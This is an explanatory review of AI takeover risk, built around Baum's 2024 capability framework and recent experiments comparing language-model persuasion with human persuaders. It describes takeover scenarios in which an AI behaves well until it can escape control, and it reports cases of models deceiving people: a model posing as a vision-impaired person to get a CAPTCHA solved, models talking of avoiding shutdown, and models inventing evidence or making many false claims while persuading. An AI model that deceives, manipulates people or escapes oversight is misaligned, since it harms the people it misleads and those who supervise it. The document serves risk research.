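# Social manipulation by language models and the risk of AI takeover: how they compare with other AI methods

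## The claim and the capabilities it compares

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain control of the world's future, so that humans can no longer decide it or shut the systems down. The worry goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about an "ultraintelligent machine". For most of the time since then it concerned machines that nobody had built, but it now extends to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to predict text, then to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. In 2023 some commentators warned that such models, or their near successors, could take over the world. Others disputed this, and the question came up at a White House press conference.

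*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024), published in *Risk Analysis*, lists what an AI system might need in order to take over and compares the list with what language models could do. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a research organisation, judged that the models available at the time fell well short. He also raised the possibility that language models could supply one of the needed abilities, getting people to help, while other kinds of AI supplied strategic planning and the ability to improve the AI's own intelligence.

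### Two forms of takeover

In the rapid form, a single AI system quickly gains massive capabilities, perhaps by improving its own code or commandeering computing power, and then overcomes any humans and rival AIs that oppose it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this version central to his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes the stages. Researchers build a "seed" AI, which comes to contribute more to its own improvement than they do. It works out a long-term plan, behaves well while that is useful, escapes human control if it has to, and acts openly only at the end.

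Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, doubts that failure would look like this and expects something slower. Machine learning is good at achieving goals that someone can measure. Trying many strategies and keeping whatever works can get Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't help Bob find out whether he should. In this scenario, as systems improve, measurable goals increasingly prevail over those that are hard to measure. Companies learn to manipulate consumers and capture regulators, police forces learn to produce a sense of security, and human reasoning gradually loses its influence over events without any moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Christiano also describes a more abrupt failure that could follow, in which influence-seeking systems stay useful and innocuous until society could no longer recover from many of them failing at once.

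*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes the gradual form in more economic terms. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines natural language processing with planning. Software firms turn it into an assistant for managers, who find that it can do nearly all of their job, including some of the conflict resolution. Companies that do not automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually use up resources such as farmland and drinking water, which humans need and machines do not. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of dropping out. The ending stays the same, and no system has to plot against anyone to bring it about.

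A system attempting a rapid takeover must influence the particular people who could stop it, above all those who train and supervise it. In a gradual takeover, AI systems would influence consumers, voters, managers and officials, and much of this influence would be hard to tell from ordinary selling and lobbying.

### Bostrom's six capabilities and Baum's seventh characteristic

Bostrom named six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control. According to *Superintelligence 8*, he counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Baum kept the six headings but left out that threshold, and defined each as something an AI system can do. The table gives Baum's definitions in brief, along with the uses that he and the reading group's summary describe.

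| Capability | What the AI system can do | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification (C1) | Raise its own cognitive capability, by getting more computing power, copying itself or rewriting its code | Starting a loop in which one gain helps to produce the next |
| Strategizing (C2) | Form plans for distant goals in a complex environment with intelligent opponents | Reaching those goals despite opposition |
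| Social manipulation (C3) | Get people and institutions to help it, knowingly or not | Escaping human control, winning support, steering decisions |
| Hacking (C4) | Find and exploit security flaws in computer systems | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control |
| Technology research (C5) | Create new technologies, leading the work itself | Military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity (C6) | Earn income, or automate parts of the economy | Paying for the rest; making human workers unnecessary |

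Baum added dangerous goals (C7) to these, meaning goals that would lead the system both to take over and to use its control catastrophically. The system need not aim for catastrophe. If its goal were to maximise economic production, for example, it might automate the whole economy and leave most people to starve.

Baum warns that the characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient for takeover. In an earlier review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to humans with that of a man to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the better comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

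Baum joins the seven characteristics in a formula:

R = P<sub>T</sub>(C1…C6) × P<sub>K</sub>(C7)

R is the risk of takeover catastrophe from a particular AI system or group of systems. P<sub>T</sub> is the probability that it would be able to take over, which depends on the six capabilities. P<sub>K</sub> is the probability that it would take over with catastrophic results if it could, which depends on its goals. (One sentence in the paper makes P<sub>T</sub> depend on C7 as well, evidently a slip for P<sub>K</sub>.) R is the product of the two probabilities, so a system that lacks either the ability or the tendency to take over poses no risk of this kind.

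The formula does not state how the six capabilities combine into P<sub>T</sub>. Baum left this open because the capabilities aid one another. Persuading an employee to reveal a password is social manipulation that aids hacking, and business profits can pay for research. Unlisted capabilities may also matter, and there has never been a takeover from which to estimate the relation. How the capabilities combine can greatly affect P<sub>T</sub>. For example, suppose a system had a 50 per cent chance of having each of the six capabilities, independently of the others. P<sub>T</sub> would be about 1.6 per cent if takeover required all six, and about 98 per cent if any one were enough.

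In his chapter, Bostrom leans somewhat towards the second picture, because an AI that was strong in a narrow skill such as AI research might use it to build the skills it lacked. Baum leans towards the first, at least for strategizing, because he finds it hard to imagine a takeover without a good deal of it. He regards intelligence amplification as particularly important for a rapid takeover, in which one system has to pull far ahead of everyone else.

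Other writers' lists overlap with this one. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, engineering, business, military or political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and those models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over humans. Baum matches these properties to C2 through C6. Intelligence amplification is missing, which fits Carlsmith's remark that he is less focused than some on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system's gains in ability help it make further gains. Critch's combination of language and planning, with the economic growth that follows from it, matches C2, C3 and C6. Two 2023 works on AI systems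 that deceive their supervisors, one by Carlsmith and one by Ngo and colleagues, match C2, C3 and C7.

Strategizing and social manipulation appear in every account, and Baum tentatively infers that these two may be especially important. This agreement deserves only modest weight because the accounts draw on a shared literature (Carlsmith cites Bostrom, Christiano and Ngo) and none is based on an observed takeover.

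### Social manipulation, persuasion and manipulation

Baum's term "social manipulation" is much broader than the everyday word "manipulation" and covers persuasion, trade, deception, distraction and coercion. It would include an AI system hiring a contractor at the market rate and describing the job truthfully, though few people would call that manipulation. Persuasion is narrower and means changing what someone believes or does by giving reasons that the person can inspect. Manipulation in the narrow sense is influence through deception, pressure or exploiting a weakness.

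Researchers differ slightly in how they define persuasion and manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for influence that a person could at least in theory resist. The term covers both rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Plenty of manipulation involves no falsehood, such as playing on someone's emotions to get a favour. The paper excludes coercion from persuasion because coercion works through incentives that the target cannot resist.

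*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Google DeepMind, keeps this scheme and also distinguishes nudging, which changes how someone's options are laid out. Its main outcome measure was how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour after a conversation with a model. The researchers called this "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because honest and manipulative moves could both have contributed. A reported persuasion effect is therefore not enough to tell which kind of influence produced it.

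A real conversation can mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. They also point out that rational persuasion can lead to harm when someone lacks a relevant fact, as when a person has excellent reasons to give a child a nutritious meal but no way of knowing that the child is allergic to it. This matters for takeover because an AI system could make only true statements and still select them to suit a hidden goal. Still, if people can inspect the reasons an AI system gives, they can check them and show them to someone else, which gives a supervisor some protection that they would not have against a well-made lie.

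### Language models, planners and other methods

A language model produces text one short piece, or token, at a time, choosing each one based on the text so far. When developers connect it to tools, some of that text can serve as commands, such as a search query, a line of code, or an email.

A planner is a program that searches over possible actions and their consequences and picks the best sequence. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, works partly in this way. Carlsmith counts it as a planner but notes that its model of the world covers only the game, so it does not represent power over people. He contrasts it with a language model that writes an excellent business plan because a user asked for one, without choosing any action to advance a goal. Strategizing in Baum's sense requires a broader model of the world than AlphaGo has, and more than the ability to write a good plan.

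Reinforcement learning trains a system to favour actions whose outcomes earn reward. It is a training method, not a type of system, and developers apply it to game-playing programs, robots and, in the later stages of training, language models. Recommender systems rank posts, videos or adverts by how each user is likely to respond. They determine much of what people read and watch, without needing to write any text themselves.

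### How language models scored in 2024

Baum's grading, from a July 2024 paper, is now dated because it describes models of roughly the same generation as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He found some sign of all six capabilities in these models, but "substantial promise" only in social manipulation and economic productivity.

Strategizing was the weakest of the capabilities. In one test Baum cited, researchers asked GPT-4 for sentences that would still make sense with the words in reverse order, such as "Alice likes Bob". Even with a hint to use the pattern noun, verb, noun, the model offered "We need both to survive", which makes no sense in reverse. The test requires looking only a few words ahead, which is far simpler than planning against opponents, so failing it gave little reason to expect the model to succeed at such planning. Researchers had also seen models produce text about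 avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. Baum thought this was weak evidence of real strategy, because the models might only have been reproducing patterns in the text they had learned from.

For social manipulation, Baum cited an incident that OpenAI reported in 2023. A language model asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated visitors. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. Baum called the incident anecdotal and also cited a more systematic study, in which models played a game where one player was secretly a killer. The more advanced models did better, but a game is a far simpler social setting than the real world. Models also made errors that could give them away or limit their usefulness. They invented facts, and when someone asked ChatGPT for managerial advice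 on creating a new universe, it gave tips suited to a small business.

Baum based the rating for economic productivity on studies in which language models raised the output of workers, especially less skilled ones. Against this he weighed the models' tendency to invent facts and the heavy losses that developers were making at the time. In hacking and technology research, he saw language models as tools that people used, not as systems acting on their own. Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it fabricated results.

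Intelligence amplification had been demonstrated on a small scale. In one case, language models wrote a million programming problems with solutions, which researchers then used to improve the models' own coding. But such methods worked only in particular domains, and large companies were driving overall progress in AI with money, hardware and human researchers. Baum said he would be much more concerned if existing models were doing most of the leading research on new ones.

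He concluded that P<sub>T</sub> for the models of 2024 was low, perhaps very low. He did not put it at zero, because the models might have undiscovered or hidden abilities and because nobody is certain what takeover requires. GCRI's web summary, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, is harsher, finding "significant limitations" even in the two capabilities with better ratings. Later models have cast doubt on several of these ratings, including the one for planning.

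### The conjecture in four parts

Baum made his conjecture in a short passage on systems that use language models as components. He wrote about existing systems such as Cicero, which joined a language model to planning software to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, and ChemCrow, which gave a language model chemistry tools that human experts had designed. If takeover requires the listed characteristics, Baum wrote, it is "plausible" that language models would be relatively skilled at social manipulation and some aspects of economic productivity, while intelligence amplification and strategizing might require other types of AI. In that case, systems containing language models "may be the most viable means of causing takeover catastrophe". He did not say whether the language model would be the main component or a minor one, and he left the analysis of specific systems to later work.

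This is a heavily hedged claim, and it runs together several assertions that evidence could support or undermine separately:

- (a) Social manipulation is a relative strength of language models, something they do better than most of the other things on the list.
- (b) Language models are better at it than other AI methods are.
- (c) Strategizing and intelligence amplification need other kinds of AI.
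- (d) A compound system, one built from several parts of which at least one is a language model, is therefore the likeliest route to takeover.

Part (b) is only implicit in Baum's text, but the argument needs it. Part (a) compares the abilities of one kind of system, while part (b) compares different kinds of system at one task, and either could be true without the other. Conversation might be a language model's strongest ability, for example, and a recommender system might still influence more people. Most of the available experiments do not compare language models with other software. Akbulut and colleagues cite studies in which language models were more persuasive than political consultants and than human persuaders with a financial incentive, but these compare models only with people. There is at least some reason to expect language models to have an advantage over other software. El-Sayed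 and colleagues observe that a conversational system can adjust its approach to each reply and work in small steps over a long exchange, and that humans review very few of the conversations.

Part (c) depends largely on what counts as another kind of AI. If a language model plans well only after reinforcement learning, readers will disagree about whether a different method supplied the planning or the language model learned to plan. The claim is clearest when it concerns separate components, such as a search program that chooses moves and a language model that puts them into words. On that reading, a language model that could pursue long projects against opposition without such a program would be evidence against (c). It would also make language models more dangerous, because one model could do what Baum expected to require several systems.

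Part (d) depends on more than the other three parts do. One factor is how the six capabilities combine, which Baum's formula does not specify. A compound system has the clearest advantage if takeover requires all or most of them and no single method provides them. Another is which systems it is compared with. Baum's paper allows comparison with every possible AI system, while GCRI makes the narrower claim that compound systems may be the most viable means of takeover "involving LLMs", which does not rank them against AI systems without a language model. The form of takeover also matters. Critch's story begins with an algorithm that combines language and planning, the kind of combination Baum had in mind, but competition between firms drives the later events, and a ranking of AI methods by their abilities does not account for that competition.

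## Persuasion by argument: how language models do it and how they compare with people

Persuasion by argument is the most thoroughly measured of the many kinds of influence that Baum's "social manipulation" covers. In a typical experiment, a volunteer rates agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discusses it in writing with a language model instructed to argue one side, and then rates it again. A control group has no such discussion. An effect of 10 percentage points means that people who talked to the model ended up, on average, 10 points closer to its side than the control group did. "Argument" is a loose term here, because a fair share of the models' claims in these experiments are false and participants mostly fail to notice.

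The results bear mainly on part (a) of Baum's conjecture, that social manipulation is a relative strength of language models.

### What a language model draws on when it argues

Much of the text a language model learns to predict is argument, such as newspaper columns, parliamentary debates, court judgments, advertisements and long quarrels on internet forums. A model predicts the next sentence of a column against rent control better if it has learned the studies that such columns cite, and the next reply in a forum thread better if it has learned which objection people usually raise at that point and how the other side answers it. The training text also comes in many styles, so a model can put the same case as a policy briefing or as a message from a chatty neighbour. Learning to predict text does not give the model an aim, so a model with only this training will continue an argument on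 either side or drift into a different document.

Post-training teaches the model to use this material in conversation. Developers train the model on sample dialogues so that it learns to answer the last message, then reward the answers that raters prefer. Raters tend to prefer fluent, organised and well-informed replies, and these qualities also help to persuade people, even if nobody intended that. The prompt tells the model which side to take and perhaps how to argue for it. During the conversation, everything the other person writes becomes part of the text that the model is continuing. If someone writes that rents in her town doubled after controls ended, the next reply can discuss that example, offer figures from other towns and return to the main argument within a second or so.

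### Model size, training and prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) investigated which of these factors matter most. Their study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* and is the largest of its kind. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults discussed one or more of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

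GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, was 2.9 points (41 per cent) more persuasive in conversation than when participants only read a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the gap was 3.6 points (52 per cent). *Levers* found a sizeable gap in two separate studies with different models, whereas *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

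Larger models persuaded more. To isolate the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pre-training, the text-prediction stage, added about 1.8 points. Across all the models, including commercial ones, it added about 1.6. The researchers found no reliable relation among commercial models alone, probably because each developer post-trains its models in its own undisclosed way. GPT-4o shows how much post-training can matter. OpenAI released two versions less than eight months apart, apparently of the same size, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. It also beat GPT-4.5, by 11.8 points to 10.5. By comparison, the study's fitted line predicts that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points.

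OpenAI was presumably not trying to make GPT-4o better at changing political opinions. The researchers also trained models directly for persuasion, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught models to imitate a selection of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, made no detectable difference. The researchers had more success with a reward model, a second model trained on about 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener. At each turn, the language model drafted at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.3 points on open models. The smallest of them, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the earlier version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts resemble one another and leave less to choose from.

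Models of Llama's size can run on a laptop, so restricting access to the largest systems would not prevent anyone from using persuasive AI. Reinforcement learning may extend the gains. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used it to train models in artificial environments built from records of people persuading other people. Even small models improved significantly in these environments, though this is weaker evidence of persuasiveness than a change in a real listener's opinion.

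The choice of prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. *Levers* compared eight instructions, from a plain "Be as persuasive as you can" to techniques from the research literature. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the plain instruction. Two techniques that depend on engaging with a particular listener did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which recasts an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which invites people to talk through their own experiences without judgement.

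Personalisation also had little effect. The researchers gave models each participant's initial rating and the reasons behind it, and in some conditions also trained them on demographic and political details. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. At least for political issues and the kinds of personal data used here, these results count against the assumption in many warnings about AI persuasion that its power would come from fitting the message to the person.

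Models were more persuasive when they made more fact-checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81 per cent were accurate. When prompted to use facts and evidence, however, the later version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent with other prompts. It was also about 12 points less accurate than the earlier, less persuasive version.

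The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. False claims also did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appear because a model made to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

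From these results, the researchers estimated that a system with the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing. It would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which roughly 30 per cent would be inaccurate.

### From parity to an advantage over ordinary people

A few years earlier, there was little evidence that AI persuaded better than people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns* summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did equally well at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI did worse at changing intentions. Much of that research used systems older than today's language models. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*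 (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) then showed that short messages written by language models could shift attitudes even on divisive issues such as an assault weapons ban.

Live debate is a harder test of persuasion. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people each had a ten-minute written debate with either GPT-4 or another participant, on a topic such as school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81 per cent higher than when they debated a human who lacked it. When GPT-4 also lacked it, the odds were 22 per cent higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in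 a study of this size. Human opponents were no more persuasive with the information than without it.

This result seems to conflict with the negligible effect of personalisation in *Levers*. Salvi and colleagues' estimate is imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval: 26 to 161 per cent), so part of the difference may be due to chance. Message length may explain some of the rest. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more than it did. A model that has no room to present much evidence may gain more from choosing an argument that suits the listener. Neither team varied message length and personalisation together, so this explanation is still a guess.

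Critics could also object that the people in such comparisons had no particular reason to try. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) addressed this objection with an experiment in which human persuaders earned more when they succeeded. Participants took a ten-question quiz and earned more for correct answers, while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them towards an answer that was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, 67.5 per cent of the time and with human persuaders 59.9 per cent. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7 against 35.4 per cent) than for right ones (88.6 against 85.1).

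A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it did better when arguing for wrong answers. Claude's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, almost entirely because people stopped following it towards wrong answers. When someone stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later compliance with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent. The same experience with a human persuader had no significant effect. This loss of compliance would hinder an AI system that needs the same few people to cooperate for months far more than it would hinder one that talks to each person once.

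Studies of voters are of more practical interest than studies of quiz takers. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for president in 2024. Support for the model's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100. People who had favoured the other candidate shifted most. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Trump supporters shifted almost four points towards Harris after talking to a model that supported her, and the shifts in Canada and Poland averaged about ten points.

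David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American effect was not huge but well above what one would expect from video or campaign adverts. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising at under one percentage point of vote choice. The two figures are not quite comparable, since someone can warm to a candidate by three points without changing their vote. Lin and colleagues also found, as *Levers* did, that factual information was among the strongest predictors of success. Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even when instructed to stay truthful.

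### AI against prepared and well-paid experts

By 2025, language models could often beat ordinary people in written argument. Expert persuaders were harder to beat, and as late as 2021 a specialised debating system could not match professional human debaters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether leading language models still fell short of experts. Their four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

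The first three experiments concerned ten UK policy proposals. Participants chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without learning which, while a control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were told to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in *Levers*.

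The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance. To find gifted amateurs, they ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and kept roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all at least semi-finalists at a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, had three weeks' notice and spent an average of eight paid hours on research. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000, and tournament winners and debaters earned more for each conversation the closer their effect came to the AI's. A third group of experts, professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers and received £140 an hour.

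| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Four days' notice; about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
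| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters comes from an analysis that pools three experiments. The AI models in the debaters' own experiment led them by 6.0 points, which is the right figure to compare with the 4.1 points after coaching.

The researchers estimated a separate effect for every human persuader in the first two experiments, and none beat the AI average of 13.9 points. The best was a coached debater, at 9.9. The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten proposals. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

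Coaching did not clearly make the debaters more persuasive. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them. They read their old conversations with notes on how far each had moved the listener, and could see at any point what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, their messages were 19 per cent longer and contained 54 per cent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which is within the range of chance.

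This is strong evidence for part (a). Baum's evidence in 2024 was an anecdote and a game. By 2026, leading models were more persuasive in writing than highly trained people with strong incentives to win. The evidence is less informative about part (b), the comparison with other AI methods, because no recommender system or other software was tested. However, the failure of the 2021 debating system suggests that earlier approaches were weaker at this task.

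### Speed and volume

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. To test whether speed and length explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues ran some conversations in which its replies averaged 55 words and arrived after about 92 seconds. Some models wrote more than the length they were given and others wrote less, so the researchers adjusted the target every day until the overall average came close to the debaters'.

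Once slowed, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed version. Slowing it had not driven people away, since conversations with the two versions lasted about equally long.

When the AI was slowed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were each dropped by almost 12 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood dropped by about 7. They also found the slowed AI more human. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. The AI's advantage over experts therefore seems to come more from the volume of information it can deliver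 than from any special insight into the listener.

The experiment supports that conclusion but does not quite prove it. Slowing the AI also changed the length of its messages and the number of claims it made, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of speed, length and claims. Long, rapid replies may also have left people less time to think of objections. When the researchers put claims and words into the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion, but this is only a correlation because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims while holding length constant.

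The number of claims does not fully explain the results, however. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies a total of roughly four and a half. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive, so the debaters achieved more per claim. In an analysis that included the slowed AI and adjusted for the number of claims, the humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, though this too could be chance. Perhaps good debaters choose their points better, or each extra claim adds less than the one before.

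The AI's persuasiveness did not come from speed alone. Restricted to a human pace, it lost its lead over the best humans, but it was still as persuasive as an elite debater with weeks of preparation and a day of coaching, and much more persuasive than ordinary people.

Liu and colleagues suggested another explanation, that language models sound more certain. In their quiz, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and this statistically accounted for part of its advantage. The 2026 experiments do not support this explanation, because the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Claude also wrote much more than the human persuaders in the quiz, about 70 words per chat against 14, which could also have contributed to its advantage.

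This kind of advantage matters for a takeover attempt because an AI system can write at length and hold many conversations at once at almost no cost. A firm of human persuaders could match that only by hiring more staff. But the advantage depends on people reading what the system writes, so a supervisor who insisted on short answers or waited an hour between messages might remove much of it.

### Donations, and what remained after several months

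In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether people could be persuaded to give away money, rather than just agree with a statement. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a conversation with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation would achieve.

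Compared with a control group, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, while the canvassers raised it by just under 7 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who donated gave more. Participants also rated Claude higher on each of the seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, including ones Claude had not been instructed to use. The researchers suspect that people who felt convinced gave high ratings for every technique, so the ratings are weak evidence of how Claude persuaded them.

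The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted all participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policy proposals, mostly about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers detectably influenced what they did with it. This follow-up was not preregistered, meaning the researchers had not committed to its design and analysis in advance.

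Earlier studies measured what remained after a month. In *Levers*, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third did. After roughly ten months, the figure was about 14 per cent. The studies used different models and topics, so these numbers do not form a single curve, but they all show that a conversation has a small lasting effect that shrinks over time. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would renew it.

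Whether fading persuasion would hinder an AI takeover depends on how long the effect needs to last. An AI system that needed the public to accept its growing role over many years could not rely on one conversation per person. If it needed someone to approve a money transfer or grant access to a computer, an effect that lasted an afternoon would be enough.

### The people and settings in the experiments

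The participants were online volunteers who were paid to take part in studies. Hackenburg and colleagues found the AI's lead in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups they examined, so the result does not depend on one type of volunteer. But every participant had chosen to sit through a conversation of perhaps 14 minutes with somebody who wanted to change their mind, which many people would not do outside a paid study.

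The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Most people take advice on important matters from friends, colleagues, doctors or others they have learned to trust, so a model that beats a champion debater the listener has never met might still be less persuasive than a friend or relative. All the conversations were in writing, whereas canvassers ordinarily talk to people and rely heavily on voice and facial expression. The rules also put the humans at a disadvantage, since they could neither paste in prepared text nor type while waiting for a reply. No salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part, and the researchers acknowledge that some of them might do better.

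People's view of the source may also matter. The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but the persuasion still worked. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not weaken them. However, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among economists, it was less persuasive if people thought it politically biased.

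None of these experiments tested the people who would matter most in a rapid takeover, those who train and supervise AI systems. Such people know a lot about the technology and have been told to watch for manipulation. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), which reports a series of experiments on conspiracy theories, found that frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. This suggests that familiarity offers some protection. However, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and someone who uses a reliable system every day might well come to trust it more.

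### Whether the truth has an advantage

If true claims persuaded better than false ones, people would have some natural protection against an AI system that tried to mislead them. Costello and colleagues tested whether they do in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A language model then argued for or against it, and the researchers measured the change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to fact-checking.

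The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed almost all safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference in size between the two effects was not significant. GPT-4o with its usual safeguards gave similar results and promoted the theories just as readily. One participant's confidence that the government controls behaviour through aircraft trails rose from 49 to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

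On average, then, arguing for the truth changed beliefs no more than arguing against it, though it did produce more of the largest changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. Liu and colleagues' quiz also showed no advantage for the truth. People got 70 per cent of answers right without a persuader. Claude raised this by 12 points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for wrong ones. A finding from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study helps to explain why. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether the listener thought it had made things up.

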